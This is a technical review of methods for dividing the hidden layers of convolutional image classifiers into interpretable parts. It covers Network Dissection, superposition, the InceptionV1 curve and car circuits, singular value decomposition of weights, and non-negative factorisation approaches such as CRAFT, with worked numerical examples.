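# Dividing the Hidden Layers of Convolutional Networks into Working Parts: Methods, Evidence and Limits

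## What a convolutional layer computes and what it means to divide it

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a prediction, usually one score for each class on a fixed list, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the scores are mostly right. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, trace early uses to character recognition in the 1990s and wide adoption to 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat the best earlier results on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

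The hidden layers are the layers between the image and the scores, and no one specifies what each of them does. Dividing them means proposing parts, each of which takes something from the image and performs one operation that contributes to the prediction. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) describes this process with three terms from the philosophy of science. Decomposition breaks a system into parts and operations, localization matches each operation to the part that performs it, and recomposition rebuilds the behaviour from the parts to test whether the account is right.

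### One layer at one position

An image enters as three stacked grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel, and every convolutional layer takes in one stack of channels and puts out another. For each pair of an input channel and an output channel the layer holds a kernel, a small grid of weights, often three by three. In the form that the survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) gives, with the notation simplified, output channel $j$ is

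$$Y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i X_i * K_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $X_i$ is input channel $i$, $K_{ij}$ is the kernel from input channel $i$ to output channel $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias, one constant per output channel. The star stands for convolution, which places the kernel over a patch of the channel, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products, and repeats this at each position. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces any negative result with zero. The kernels that feed one output channel make up its filter.

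Take two input channels and two-by-two kernels, and look at a single position:

$$X_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad X_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first channel gives $1+0+2+0=3$, and the second gives $0-3+1+1=-1$. With a bias of $-0.5$, the total is $1.5$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the 3 in the second patch were a 6, the second channel would give $-4$, the total would be $-1.5$, and the output would be zero. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. An activation of 1.5 does not show that one input channel raised the total and the other lowered it, because the unit outputs only a value computed from their sum.

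A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so a channel detects the same pattern wherever it appears in the image. Many researchers therefore use "unit" for a whole channel as well as for a channel at one position. The filter may move several pixels at a time (the stride), a border of zeros may surround the input (padding), and a pooling step may shrink each map, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

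### Depth and skip connections

Much of the research on dividing networks uses the ResNet family, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. In the 50-layer version, the first layer outputs 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions, and the last stage outputs 2,048 channels of 7 by 7. Deeper layers therefore keep less detail about where things are and have more channels for recording what they are. A single three-by-three layer in the last stage connects 512 input channels to 512 output channels, which takes 262,144 kernels and about 2.4 million weights. These are too many to read one by one, so researchers need some way to group them.

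ResNets also contain skip connections. A block of two or three layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input $x$, and the network then adds the input back, channel by channel:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Kaiming He and colleagues introduced skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, because plain networks became less accurate as they got deeper. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate than a plain 18-layer one (28.5 against 27.9 per cent), but with skip connections the deeper network had the lower rate (25.0 against 27.9 per cent). Because of this addition, finding a feature in a layer is weak evidence that the layer computed it. If a channel holds 2.0 before a block and 2.5 after it, the block supplied only a fifth of the final value, and the rest came from earlier in the network. The follow-up paper *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) analysed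 a variant in which a signal can pass directly from one block to any other.

### Why scores and heatmaps leave the middle open

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on a chosen score. Different computations can produce the same map. Suppose the map for "violin" highlights the strings and the player's hand. One channel may detect strings and another hands, with the score adding the two. A single channel may instead require both at once. Or the hand may matter only because it cancels a negative signal from elsewhere in the picture.

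A stricter argument follows from a construction by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. Write the network as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ runs up to some hidden layer and $g$ does the rest. Now replace each channel of that layer with a random mixture of all the channels, using a rotation matrix $Q$, and let the next step undo the mixing:

$$g(Q^{T} Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated network gives the same scores as the original on every image, so any heatmap that depends only on how the score changes with the pixels is also the same. Its middle channels differ from the original's, but no number of scores and input-output heatmaps would reveal the difference. Rabiza still considers heatmaps useful for finding candidate parts, but not complete explanations on their own.

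### What drives a unit, and what the unit drives

An account of a part has to cover both its input side and its output side. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can influence it. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, give a layer-by-layer rule for its width. Written out as one sum, the width at layer $k$ is

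$$R_k = 1 + \sum_{m=1}^{k} (f_m - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{m-1}$$

Here $f_m$ is the kernel width at layer $m$, and $s_1$ to $s_{m-1}$ are the strides of the layers before it (for the first layer, their product is taken as 1). They call this the effective receptive field and use "receptive field" for the patch of the previous layer, but note that the literature mixes the two terms. In their example, a network for estimating body poses, the effective receptive field grows from 9 pixels across at the first layer to 400 at the eleventh. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) explains that neuroscientists, from whom the term "receptive field" comes, often use it in a richer sense, to mean the stimulus that excites a neuron most.

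A unit's projective field is the set of later units that it drives. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, showed why it matters. They trained a small network to determine the curvature of surfaces from their shading. The hidden units' receptive fields looked much like those of neurons in the visual cortex that researchers commonly took for edge or bar detectors, so someone who knew only what excited the units would have mistaken their function.

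Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, join the two fields in one number, the contribution of a unit to a chosen output. In its simplest version the contribution of unit $j$ is

$$c_j = h_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

that is, the activation $h_j$ times the rate at which the output $y$ changes with it. Return to the unit with activation 1.5. If raising it slightly lowers the score for "cat" at a rate of 2, its contribution to "cat" is $-3$. If the same change raises the score for "bus" at a rate of 4, its contribution to "bus" is $+6$. Its activation is 1.5 either way. The simple product is noisy, and Melander and colleagues mostly use integrated gradients, which average the rate of change over a series of steps.

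### Four things to divide

The simplest way to divide a layer is by its channels, because the network's design already separates them. A part is then one channel or a set of channels.

The useful parts of a layer may not be its individual channels. The activations of a layer at one position form a list of numbers, one per channel, and a direction is a set of weights for adding those numbers together. A single channel is the direction with a weight of one on that channel and zero on the rest. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that edge detection may correspond to some direction in channel space and to no single channel. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the general claim, which they called speculative, that features, the properties of the input that a network picks out, are directions. Considering all directions makes it more likely that the right parts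 are among the candidates, but there are infinitely many candidates, so the search method matters. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a set of directions.

Researchers can group channels by their contributions to an output instead of by their activations. They build a table of signed contributions, with one row per image and one column per channel, and look for channels that tend to raise or lower the output together. Such a group affects the output by definition, but the parts found this way depend on which output the researchers chose and how they calculated the contributions.

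The last of the four objects is the connections, which are the kernels themselves. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights that link them a circuit. The other three objects usually give parts inside one layer, whereas a circuit runs across layers and can show how one feature is built from earlier ones. The weights are the same for every image, though which ones matter depends on the image.

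Rabiza cites the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argued in 2020 that a map of subcomponents is not enough when they are as tiny, simple and numerous as the neurons of a deep network. Rabiza responds by looking for units larger than the neuron. This works only if trained networks contain such units, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Network Dissection and its labels

The best-known early attempt to name parts on a large scale took channels as its units. In 2017 Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a set of images in which people or software had marked 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, many of them pixel by pixel. They ran every image through a trained network and handled each channel in the same way:

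1. Find the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the data set.
2. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold.
3. Compare that region, $M_k$, with the region $L_c$ marked for each concept, over all relevant images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score, called "intersection over union", is the area shared by the channel's region and the concept's region, divided by their combined area. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector when its score exceeded 0.04, and named it after its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low. If each region covers 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 is enough. They report that moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is more reliable for comparing networks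 than for labeling any one channel.

Human raters gave the labels mixed support. They judged labels for units in AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 result, after it had been retrained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels and 82 per cent of the human ones.

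An earlier study had found single units no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. But when Bau and colleagues applied the rotation described above to the last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. In the longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the upper layers on a rotated and an unrotated copy and got almost equal accuracy, 51.7 and 51.9 per cent. So training tends to align concepts with channels, but accuracy does not depend on this alignment. Because the comparison was with random directions, it leaves open whether a well-chosen direction would detect a concept better than a channel does.

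The labels don't show how units work together, because the score compares one channel with one concept at a time. Two channels labelled "wheel" might add their evidence for "bus", or one might cancel the other when the wheel belongs to a bicycle, but their overlap scores would be the same in both cases. The score also measures only what a channel responds to, not how it affects the output. A channel that detects something outside Broden's vocabulary scores poorly even if its role is clear. Bau and colleagues noted that a concept often aligns with several units in combination, but they measured single units because they wanted to know how far the network had separated its concepts. Nine years later, Melander and colleagues analyse groups of units instead.

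### Units with several meanings

A label per channel also assumes that a channel has one meaning. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1, a classifier also known as GoogLeNet, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property shared by all three and concluded that there was none. Such a unit is called polysemantic. Polysemantic units also make the connections between units harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can read its weight as any one of them.

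One hypothesis for why this happens, called superposition, is that a layer stores more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two channels might store three features in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Each channel then responds to two features. The activation $(0.6,0.8)$ is also ambiguous, because it could come from the third feature at full strength or from the first two together at partial strength. The scheme works well only if features rarely occur together, because then such an activation nearly always comes from a single feature.

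The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues against conflating polysemanticity with superposition. If two features lie along the directions $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ in two channels, both channels are polysemantic even though there are enough channels for both features, and a little algebra recovers each feature exactly. Polysemanticity is observable, and superposition is one possible cause of it. Superposition makes a layer harder to divide, because a layer of 256 channels might then hold many more than 256 parts.

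### Testing a proposed part

The usual way to test a proposed part is to intervene on it. Ablation tests whether the part is necessary by switching it off, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and measuring what the network can no longer do. Preservation tests whether the part is sufficient by switching off everything else in the layer and measuring what the network can still do. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose two channels each carry enough evidence to recognise a bus. Ablating either one changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary, yet preserving either one keeps the bus score intact. If the network instead needs wheels and windows together, each from its own channel, ablating either channel destroys the prediction, and preserving only one is not enough. Melander and colleagues report both tests for this reason. One weakness of ablation is that it can put later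 layers into states that no ordinary image produces.

Faithfulness is how closely a proposed part matches the original network's behaviour on the task it is meant to explain. A part can do the task as well as the network and still not be faithful. For example, if the full network and the part on its own each recognise 80 per cent of buses but miss different ones, the part is a poor explanation of the network.

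## Case studies of single networks, layer by layer

Researchers can find a network's parts by reading its weights one connection at a time. This is slow, so those who do it usually study a single trained network. The best-known example is the Circuits series, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, then at OpenAI, published in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. They mainly studied InceptionV1, the image classifier in which one unit responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs.

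A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the two units it connects respond to, so the Circuits researchers began by naming units. They relied largely on feature visualisation, in which a program starts from a meaningless image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. They also looked at photographs that strongly activate the unit. Then they took the kernel connecting two named units and read it as a spatial map. A positive weight in the top row means that the earlier feature raises the later unit's activation when it appears in the upper part of the patch, while a negative weight there means that it lowers the activation.

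### The car detector

Unit 447 in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1, responds to cars. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Circuits researchers explained this. In the previous layer, mixed4b, they picked out the three units with the largest weights into the car unit. These responded to windows, wheels and car bodies. The kernels also make the car unit respond to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom.

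An example with invented weights shows how a unit can detect the arrangement of parts by adding weighted inputs. Suppose each kernel is a single column, with weights from top to bottom of $(1, 0, -1)$ for windows and $(-1, 0, 1)$ for wheels, and the bias is $-1.5$. A car the right way up has windows in the top row and wheels in the bottom row, so the total is $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and the unit fires. An upside-down car gives $-1 - 1 - 1.5 = -3.5$, which ReLU turns into zero. Windows in the top row with no wheels give $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which also becomes zero.

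Olah and colleagues expected to find another unit for cars alone in the next layer, but did not. Instead, the car unit's output goes to several units that respond mainly to dogs. The researchers take this as evidence for superposition, since the network already had a unit for cars alone and then mixed its signal with others. A working part can therefore match a single channel in one layer and be spread over several in the next.

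The evidence for the car circuit consists of names for four units and the pattern of the kernels between them. An automatic method by Rajaram and colleagues later recovered the same four units and others selective for cars.

Olah and colleagues traced a longer circuit for dog heads, across four layers. One chain of units responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image chain to heads facing right. Each chain inhibits the other, and the final units combine the two to respond to a head facing either way. They found this surprising, because the network could have ignored direction from the start and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also note that some features of heads reach the final units more directly, bypassing both chains. The two-chain diagram is therefore accurate for the connections it shows but doesn't fully explain how the final units work.

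### How the weights build a curve

The most thorough work in the series concerns ten units in mixed3b, the fifth convolutional layer. These units respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this description before asking how the weights produce the behaviour.

Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly unit 379 had responded to them. His four groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images. When the unit fired strongly, the patch nearly always held a curve. But the unit fires in only about 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and it responded weakly or not at all to most of the patches labelled as curves.

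To decide how much the weak responses matter, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its size. If a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of patches and 400 on a hundredth of them, the weak responses add 1 to its average output and the strong ones add 4. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55 per cent of the average output of unit 379. The researchers attributed the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. When they visualised what had excited the unit in such patches, many contained faint curves. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on their own interpretation of nearly half of the unit's output.

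Drawn curves gave cleaner results, because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation responded instead. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the researchers describe the units as fragile. The ten units do not cover every orientation, but *Curve Detectors* mentions other units, each responding to two orientations, that help fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve features that nobody had found by examining single units.

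The follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), explains how earlier layers build these responses. According to Rabiza's summary, the researchers sorted the units of the first five convolutional layers into families, then traced the weights from family to family. The chain starts with Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a given width and direction. These feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those then feed the curve detectors of mixed3b.

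The last step is the easiest to see in the weights. A five-by-five kernel links an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, and its positive weights lie along a curve. With invented numbers, the kernel for an arch might be

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&3&2&0\\2&0&0&0&2\\1&0&-1&0&1\\0&-1&-1&-1&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the early detector outputs 1 at the five positions that form the arch: the middle three in the top row and the two at the ends of the second row. The sum is $2+3+2+2+2=11$. If it outputs 1 all along the top row, as it would for a flatter shape, the sum is 7, and for a vertical line down the middle it is 1. With a bias of $-8$, only the arch would activate the later unit. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, so an arch bending the opposite way suppresses the unit. The pattern of weights rotates with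 the later unit's preferred orientation.

These kernels approximate what the network computes. In many places, InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels with a layer of one-by-one kernels before applying larger ones. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights to get one kernel per pair of units, which they acknowledge ignores a ReLU in between.

The researchers then rebuilt the circuit in a blank network, setting its weights by hand, family by family, according to their account of how curves arise. When shown the same drawn curves, the rebuilt units responded approximately as the originals did over a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a diagram, because setting weights by hand requires turning every step of the explanation into numbers, including vague steps that could go unnoticed in words, and a wrong number changes what the unit does.

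The match shows only that the described mechanism is enough to produce roughly the right kind of curve detection. Drawn curves are simpler than photographs, and the original detectors also respond to faint and partial curves in cluttered scenes, where the small weights left out of the copy could have more effect.

### When feature visualisations mislead

Much of this work relies on feature visualisation to identify what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues argue that the method shows what causes a unit to fire, because everything in the generated picture is there to make the unit fire more. Photographs give weaker evidence, because the feature a person notices may only appear alongside the one that activated the unit. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks, but the unit responds to their curved rims.

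Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, attacked the method in three ways. They began by building circuits into a network that make a unit's visualisation show any pattern they choose, while its behaviour on ordinary images has nothing to do with that pattern. A simple version of such a unit is easy to write down. Let $a(x)$ be the unit's normal response to an image $x$, let $d(x)$ be the response of a decoy, and let $s(x)$ be 1 for artificial-looking images and 0 for photographs. With a large constant $k$, define

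$$u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a(x) - k\,s(x)\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(x) - k\,(1 - s(x))\big)$$

With $a=3$, $d=5$ and $k=100$, the second term vanishes on a photograph and the unit outputs 3, its normal response. On an artificial image, the first term vanishes and the unit outputs 5, the decoy's response. A program that searches for the artificial image that most excites the unit will therefore produce whatever excites the decoy.

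Someone has to plant such a circuit, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks nobody has tampered with process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. The image that excites a unit most may therefore reach it along a path through the earlier layers that photographs hardly use, which is a serious problem for a method meant to find those paths. They also prove that feature visualisation gives reliable understanding of only a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks treated as black boxes. Intuitively, two functions can reach their maximum at the same image and differ on every other one, and only strong assumptions about the network can rule that out.

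*Curve Detectors*, written three years earlier, partly answers this criticism. Cammarata and colleagues warned that a unit might behave quite differently when it fires weakly, or might respond weakly to a second kind of image that never appears in the visualisation. They therefore hand-labelled patches, drew curves and rotated photographs, and none of these tests depends on a visualisation being typical. The rebuilt circuit also supports the curve account, since a badly misnamed family in the early layers would probably have spoiled the match on drawn curves.

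The car and dog circuits are more open to doubt. Olah and colleagues considered a visualisation together with photographs that excite the unit "already quite a strong argument" for a name. After the results of Geirhos and colleagues, that argument has to rely more on the photographs, which cannot separate a feature from whatever usually accompanies it. The two groups agree more than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. In the conference slides for that paper, Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

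### Omitted weights and chosen cases

A circuit diagram shows only a few of the connections into a unit, even when every name in it is correct. Olah and colleagues say that the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. Small weights can add up. If three large kernels together contribute $+6$ to a unit's total and 400 others contribute $-0.01$ each, the others subtract 4, which may determine whether the unit fires. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its importance, because a unit that is inactive on the images in question sends nothing forward, however large its weight. When Rajaram and colleagues chose units by weight size and removed them from a retrained InceptionV1, its accuracy hardly changed.

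Olah and colleagues propose a suitable test: editing the weights and checking whether the network changes as the explanation predicts. The rebuilt curve circuit passes a related test because it works without the unexplained weights, though the original may still use them.

It is also hard to say how typical these circuits are. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly for convenience, since curves are easy to draw and the units are close enough to the input to trace every connection back to the pixels. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They add that the main function of a family of units is usually clear at a glance and only the full investigation takes so long. However, a glance is only enough to name the units, and the evidence for the curve circuit comes from the months of testing.

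Olah and colleagues also found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, a 50-layer ResNet and networks trained to recognise places. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns what the units respond to, so the weights that build a curve in VGG19 could still differ from those in InceptionV1. The uncertainty grows with depth. In mixed4a, the layer after the curve detectors, one unit looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until photographs showed that it fires for the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues use it as an example of how subjective such names can be. The unit belongs to a group that seems to specialise in three-dimensional shape and sits in one of the parallel branches that InceptionV1 has at each stage.

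### A network small enough to follow whole

In a much smaller network, researchers can follow entire layers instead of selected units. Sebastian, Sur and colleagues (2021), in *Signal-to-signal neural networks for improved spike estimation from calcium imaging data*, trained one with 8,790 trainable parameters. It uses a recording of a brain cell's glow to estimate when the cell's electrical spikes occurred. The glow comes from an indicator, a dye or protein that lights up when calcium enters the cell. The spikes are brief, but the glow changes slowly and is noisy, so the recording blurs the spikes together.

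The signal varies over time and has no height or width, so the kernels slide along one dimension. A convolutional layer takes in the recording, three hidden layers apply the same weights at each time step, and a final convolutional layer puts out the estimated spike signal. To see what each layer does, Sebastian and colleagues fed in a recording and plotted each layer's total response:

1. The input layer smooths out small variations and keeps the overall shape of the signal.
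2. The first hidden layer separates the places where spikes may have occurred.
3. The second and third hidden layers change this picture only a little.
4. The output layer does most of the remaining refinement, strengthening the signal at spikes and weakening it at false candidates.

The weights support the description of the input layer, since its filters mainly pass slow changes, below about 5 cycles per second. For the hidden layers, Sebastian and colleagues compared networks of different depth. On test recordings, the correlation between the estimates and the true spike signal was 0.640 for the three-layer network and 0.639 for a network with one hidden layer. When they trained only on recordings made with one of the two indicators, the gap was larger, with correlations of 0.622 and 0.608.

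So the task barely needs the last two hidden layers, which fits the plots. The trained three-layer network may still need them, because the one-layer network learned its weights from scratch and could have put more of the work into its other layers. Switching off the second and third layers of the original network would test this directly. Doing so might hurt performance a lot, since the output layer learned to work with what they send it. The plots also divide the network only into layers and show little about the parts within each one, because two units that do opposite things can cancel in a layer's total response.

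### Singular vectors of a weight tensor

A third approach uses every weight in a layer and does not require naming the layer's parts in advance. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) applies the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simpler pieces, to convolutional layers.

The weights first have to become a matrix. A layer with $c$ input channels, $d$ output channels and $k$-by-$k$ kernels holds a four-dimensional block of numbers, its weight tensor. Praggastis and colleagues write each filter out as one long row, which gives a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $ck^2$ columns. They write the patch of input under the filter as a column $p$ of the same length. Then $Wp$ is the list of output channels at that position, before the bias and ReLU. The decomposition is

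$$W = U S V^{T}, \qquad Wp = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i \cdot p)\,u_i$$

In each term, the right singular vector $v_i$ is a pattern in the input patch, spread over all the input channels. The product $v_i \cdot p$ measures how much of that pattern the patch contains, and the singular value $s_i$ determines how much the layer amplifies or weakens it. The left singular vector $u_i$ is the combination of output channels that receives the result.

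Take a layer with two output channels and patches of only two numbers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer multiplies the input pattern $(1,1)$ by 4, giving $(4,4)$, and the pattern $(1,-1)$ by 2, giving $(2,-2)$. Dividing each pattern by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the singular vectors, which have length 1. Both channels respond to both patterns, so inspecting one channel at a time would not reveal the two operations. A realistic layer has far fewer singular values than kernels. The ResNet layer with 262,144 kernels has at most 512 singular values.

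Another way to turn a convolution into a matrix is to write out its effect on the whole image at once. For early layers of the 16-layer network VGG-16, this gives more than three million singular values per layer. To choose between the two matrices, Praggastis and colleagues used an earlier finding that the spread of the singular values in fully connected layers predicts a network's accuracy on new images. Within each of three families of networks, the same measure accounted for between 81 and 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy when computed from their compact matrix, but 12 per cent or less when computed from the whole-image matrix. The compact matrix evidently captures something that training produces, but this doesn't establish that each singular vector is a feature the network uses.

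To interpret the singular vectors, Praggastis and colleagues looked for images that match each one strongly. In a small network for handwritten digits, ten singular vectors of the second layer were important for at least one digit, and six of these for all ten digits. One of the other four matched large black regions, most strongly where black lies just to the left of white, and the layer amplified it by a factor of 1.41. Another matched mostly white patches with narrow black edges, and the layer reduced it to 0.88 of its strength. These descriptions come from looking at pictures, much as in the Circuits articles. Praggastis and colleagues also note that their averaging of a pattern's strength over an image hides whether the pattern was concentrated in one place.

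ReLU is a bigger difficulty because it can remix the operations that the decomposition separated before they reach the next layer. In the two-channel example, it changes the output $(2,-2)$ to $(2,0)$, which is an equal mixture of the two output directions. The sign of a pattern is also arbitrary, since reversing both $v_i$ and $u_i$ leaves $W$ unchanged, but ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

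Singular vectors are at right angles to one another, whatever the network has learned. Under superposition, a layer has more features than channels and those features overlap, so the decomposition cannot recover them all.

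## Evidence from factoring recorded activations

Singular vectors describe what a layer's weights would do to any input, including inputs that never occur. Other methods start from the activations that one layer of a trained network produces on real images. Researchers record these activations for many images and look for a set of patterns, each a candidate part, that reconstruct the activations when added together in different amounts.

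The recorded activations form a matrix $A$ with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. For the last stage of a 50-layer ResNet, a thousand images give 49,000 rows and 2,048 columns. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so $A$ has no negative entries.

### Splitting a small matrix

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices that also have no negative entries:

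$$A \approx U W^{T}$$

Each row of $W^{T}$ is a part, which is a pattern across the channels. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every part at one position. Take four positions and three channels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix splits exactly into the parts $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,3)$. The first two positions contain only $(2,1,0)$, at strengths 1 and 2. The third contains only $(0,1,3)$, and the fourth contains both. The middle channel is active at all four positions, so it looks polysemantic when inspected on its own. The factorisation divides its activation between the two parts. At the fourth position, the channel's activation is 2, and each part supplies 1.

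The singular value decomposition of the same matrix also rebuilds it from two patterns, roughly $(0.73, 0.51, 0.46)$ and $(-0.54, 0.01, 0.84)$. These must be at right angles, unlike $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,3)$, and the second has a negative entry, so it can subtract from the first. Non-negative parts can only add, so one part cannot cancel what another contributes.

Once the parts are fixed, a program can describe new activations as mixtures of them. The activation $(3, 2, 1.5)$ is 1.5 times $(2,1,0)$ plus 0.5 times $(0,1,3)$. The activation $(0,4,0)$ fits badly because neither part uses the middle channel alone. Its closest non-negative mixture is about $(1.5, 1.1, 1.0)$, which misses most of the original. The difference between an activation and its closest mixture, called the reconstruction error, measures how much of the layer's activity the parts leave out.

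The best factorisation of a large matrix is too hard to find exactly, so programs hold $U$ fixed while they improve $W$, then hold $W$ fixed while they improve $U$, and repeat until the error stops falling. The result can depend on the starting point.

Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, were early to factor several layers at once. They factored the pixels of handwritten digit images together with the activations of both convolutional layers in a small classifier, so that each part had a picture and a pattern of units in each layer. With between 10 and 50 parts, the activations of a network trained on a quarter of the data (83 per cent accuracy) were easier to rebuild than those of one trained on all of it (95 per cent). The number of parts a layer needs therefore depends on both the images and how well the network has learned.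 They called their results very preliminary. They also treated each unit at each position separately, so the same stroke in two places would look like two different patterns.

### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, turned non-negative factorisation into a way of explaining a classifier one class at a time. They call the parts concepts, and find them as follows:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, such as "chain saw", whether or not it is right.
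2. Cut crops from these images, enlarge each crop to the network's input size, and run it through the network up to a chosen layer.
3. Average each channel over all positions, so that each crop becomes one row of $A$.
4. Factor $A$ into $U$ and $W$. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.
5. Look at the crops with the largest amounts of a concept to see what it represents.

They chose images by the network's prediction rather than the correct label, because the aim is to explain the network, and its mistakes may reveal a bias. Crops also avoid a problem with an earlier method, ACE, which cut out irregular segments and filled the surroundings with a constant value, which the network had not seen in training. ACE then sorted the segments into clusters, so each segment could belong to only one concept, whereas a factorisation can assign several concepts to one crop.

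For the class "chain saw", the six most influential concepts in a 50-layer ResNet seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Three of these are neither parts of a saw nor things it cuts. A ResNet also classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which appear in many pictures of people shovelling snow. A heatmap would show that the astronaut's legs mattered, but not that the network treated them as ski pants.

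Late layers can blend several things into one concept, because a classifier has to bring all images of a class together before it scores them. Fel and colleagues therefore repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer. They take the 10 per cent of crops where a puzzling concept is strongest, record their activations in the earlier layer, and factor those into sub-concepts. The levels of the resulting hierarchy are linked by the crops they share, which doesn't show that the network's weights combine the sub-concepts into the concept.

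The next step measures how much each concept affects the class score. For each crop, a program multiplies every concept's amount by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the remaining layers. It repeats this many times and records the score $Y$. If $M_i$ is the random number for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others, the importance of the concept is its total Sobol index:

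$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains in the score when every other concept is held fixed. If the score is $6M_1 + 2M_2$, the variances of the two terms are in the ratio 36 to 4, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score is $M_1 M_2$, so that the network needs both concepts together, each index is $4/7$, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because the joint effect counts towards both.

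These scores measure how the network behaves on rebuilt activations, so no concept's score can reflect how anything the factorisation leaves out affects the output.

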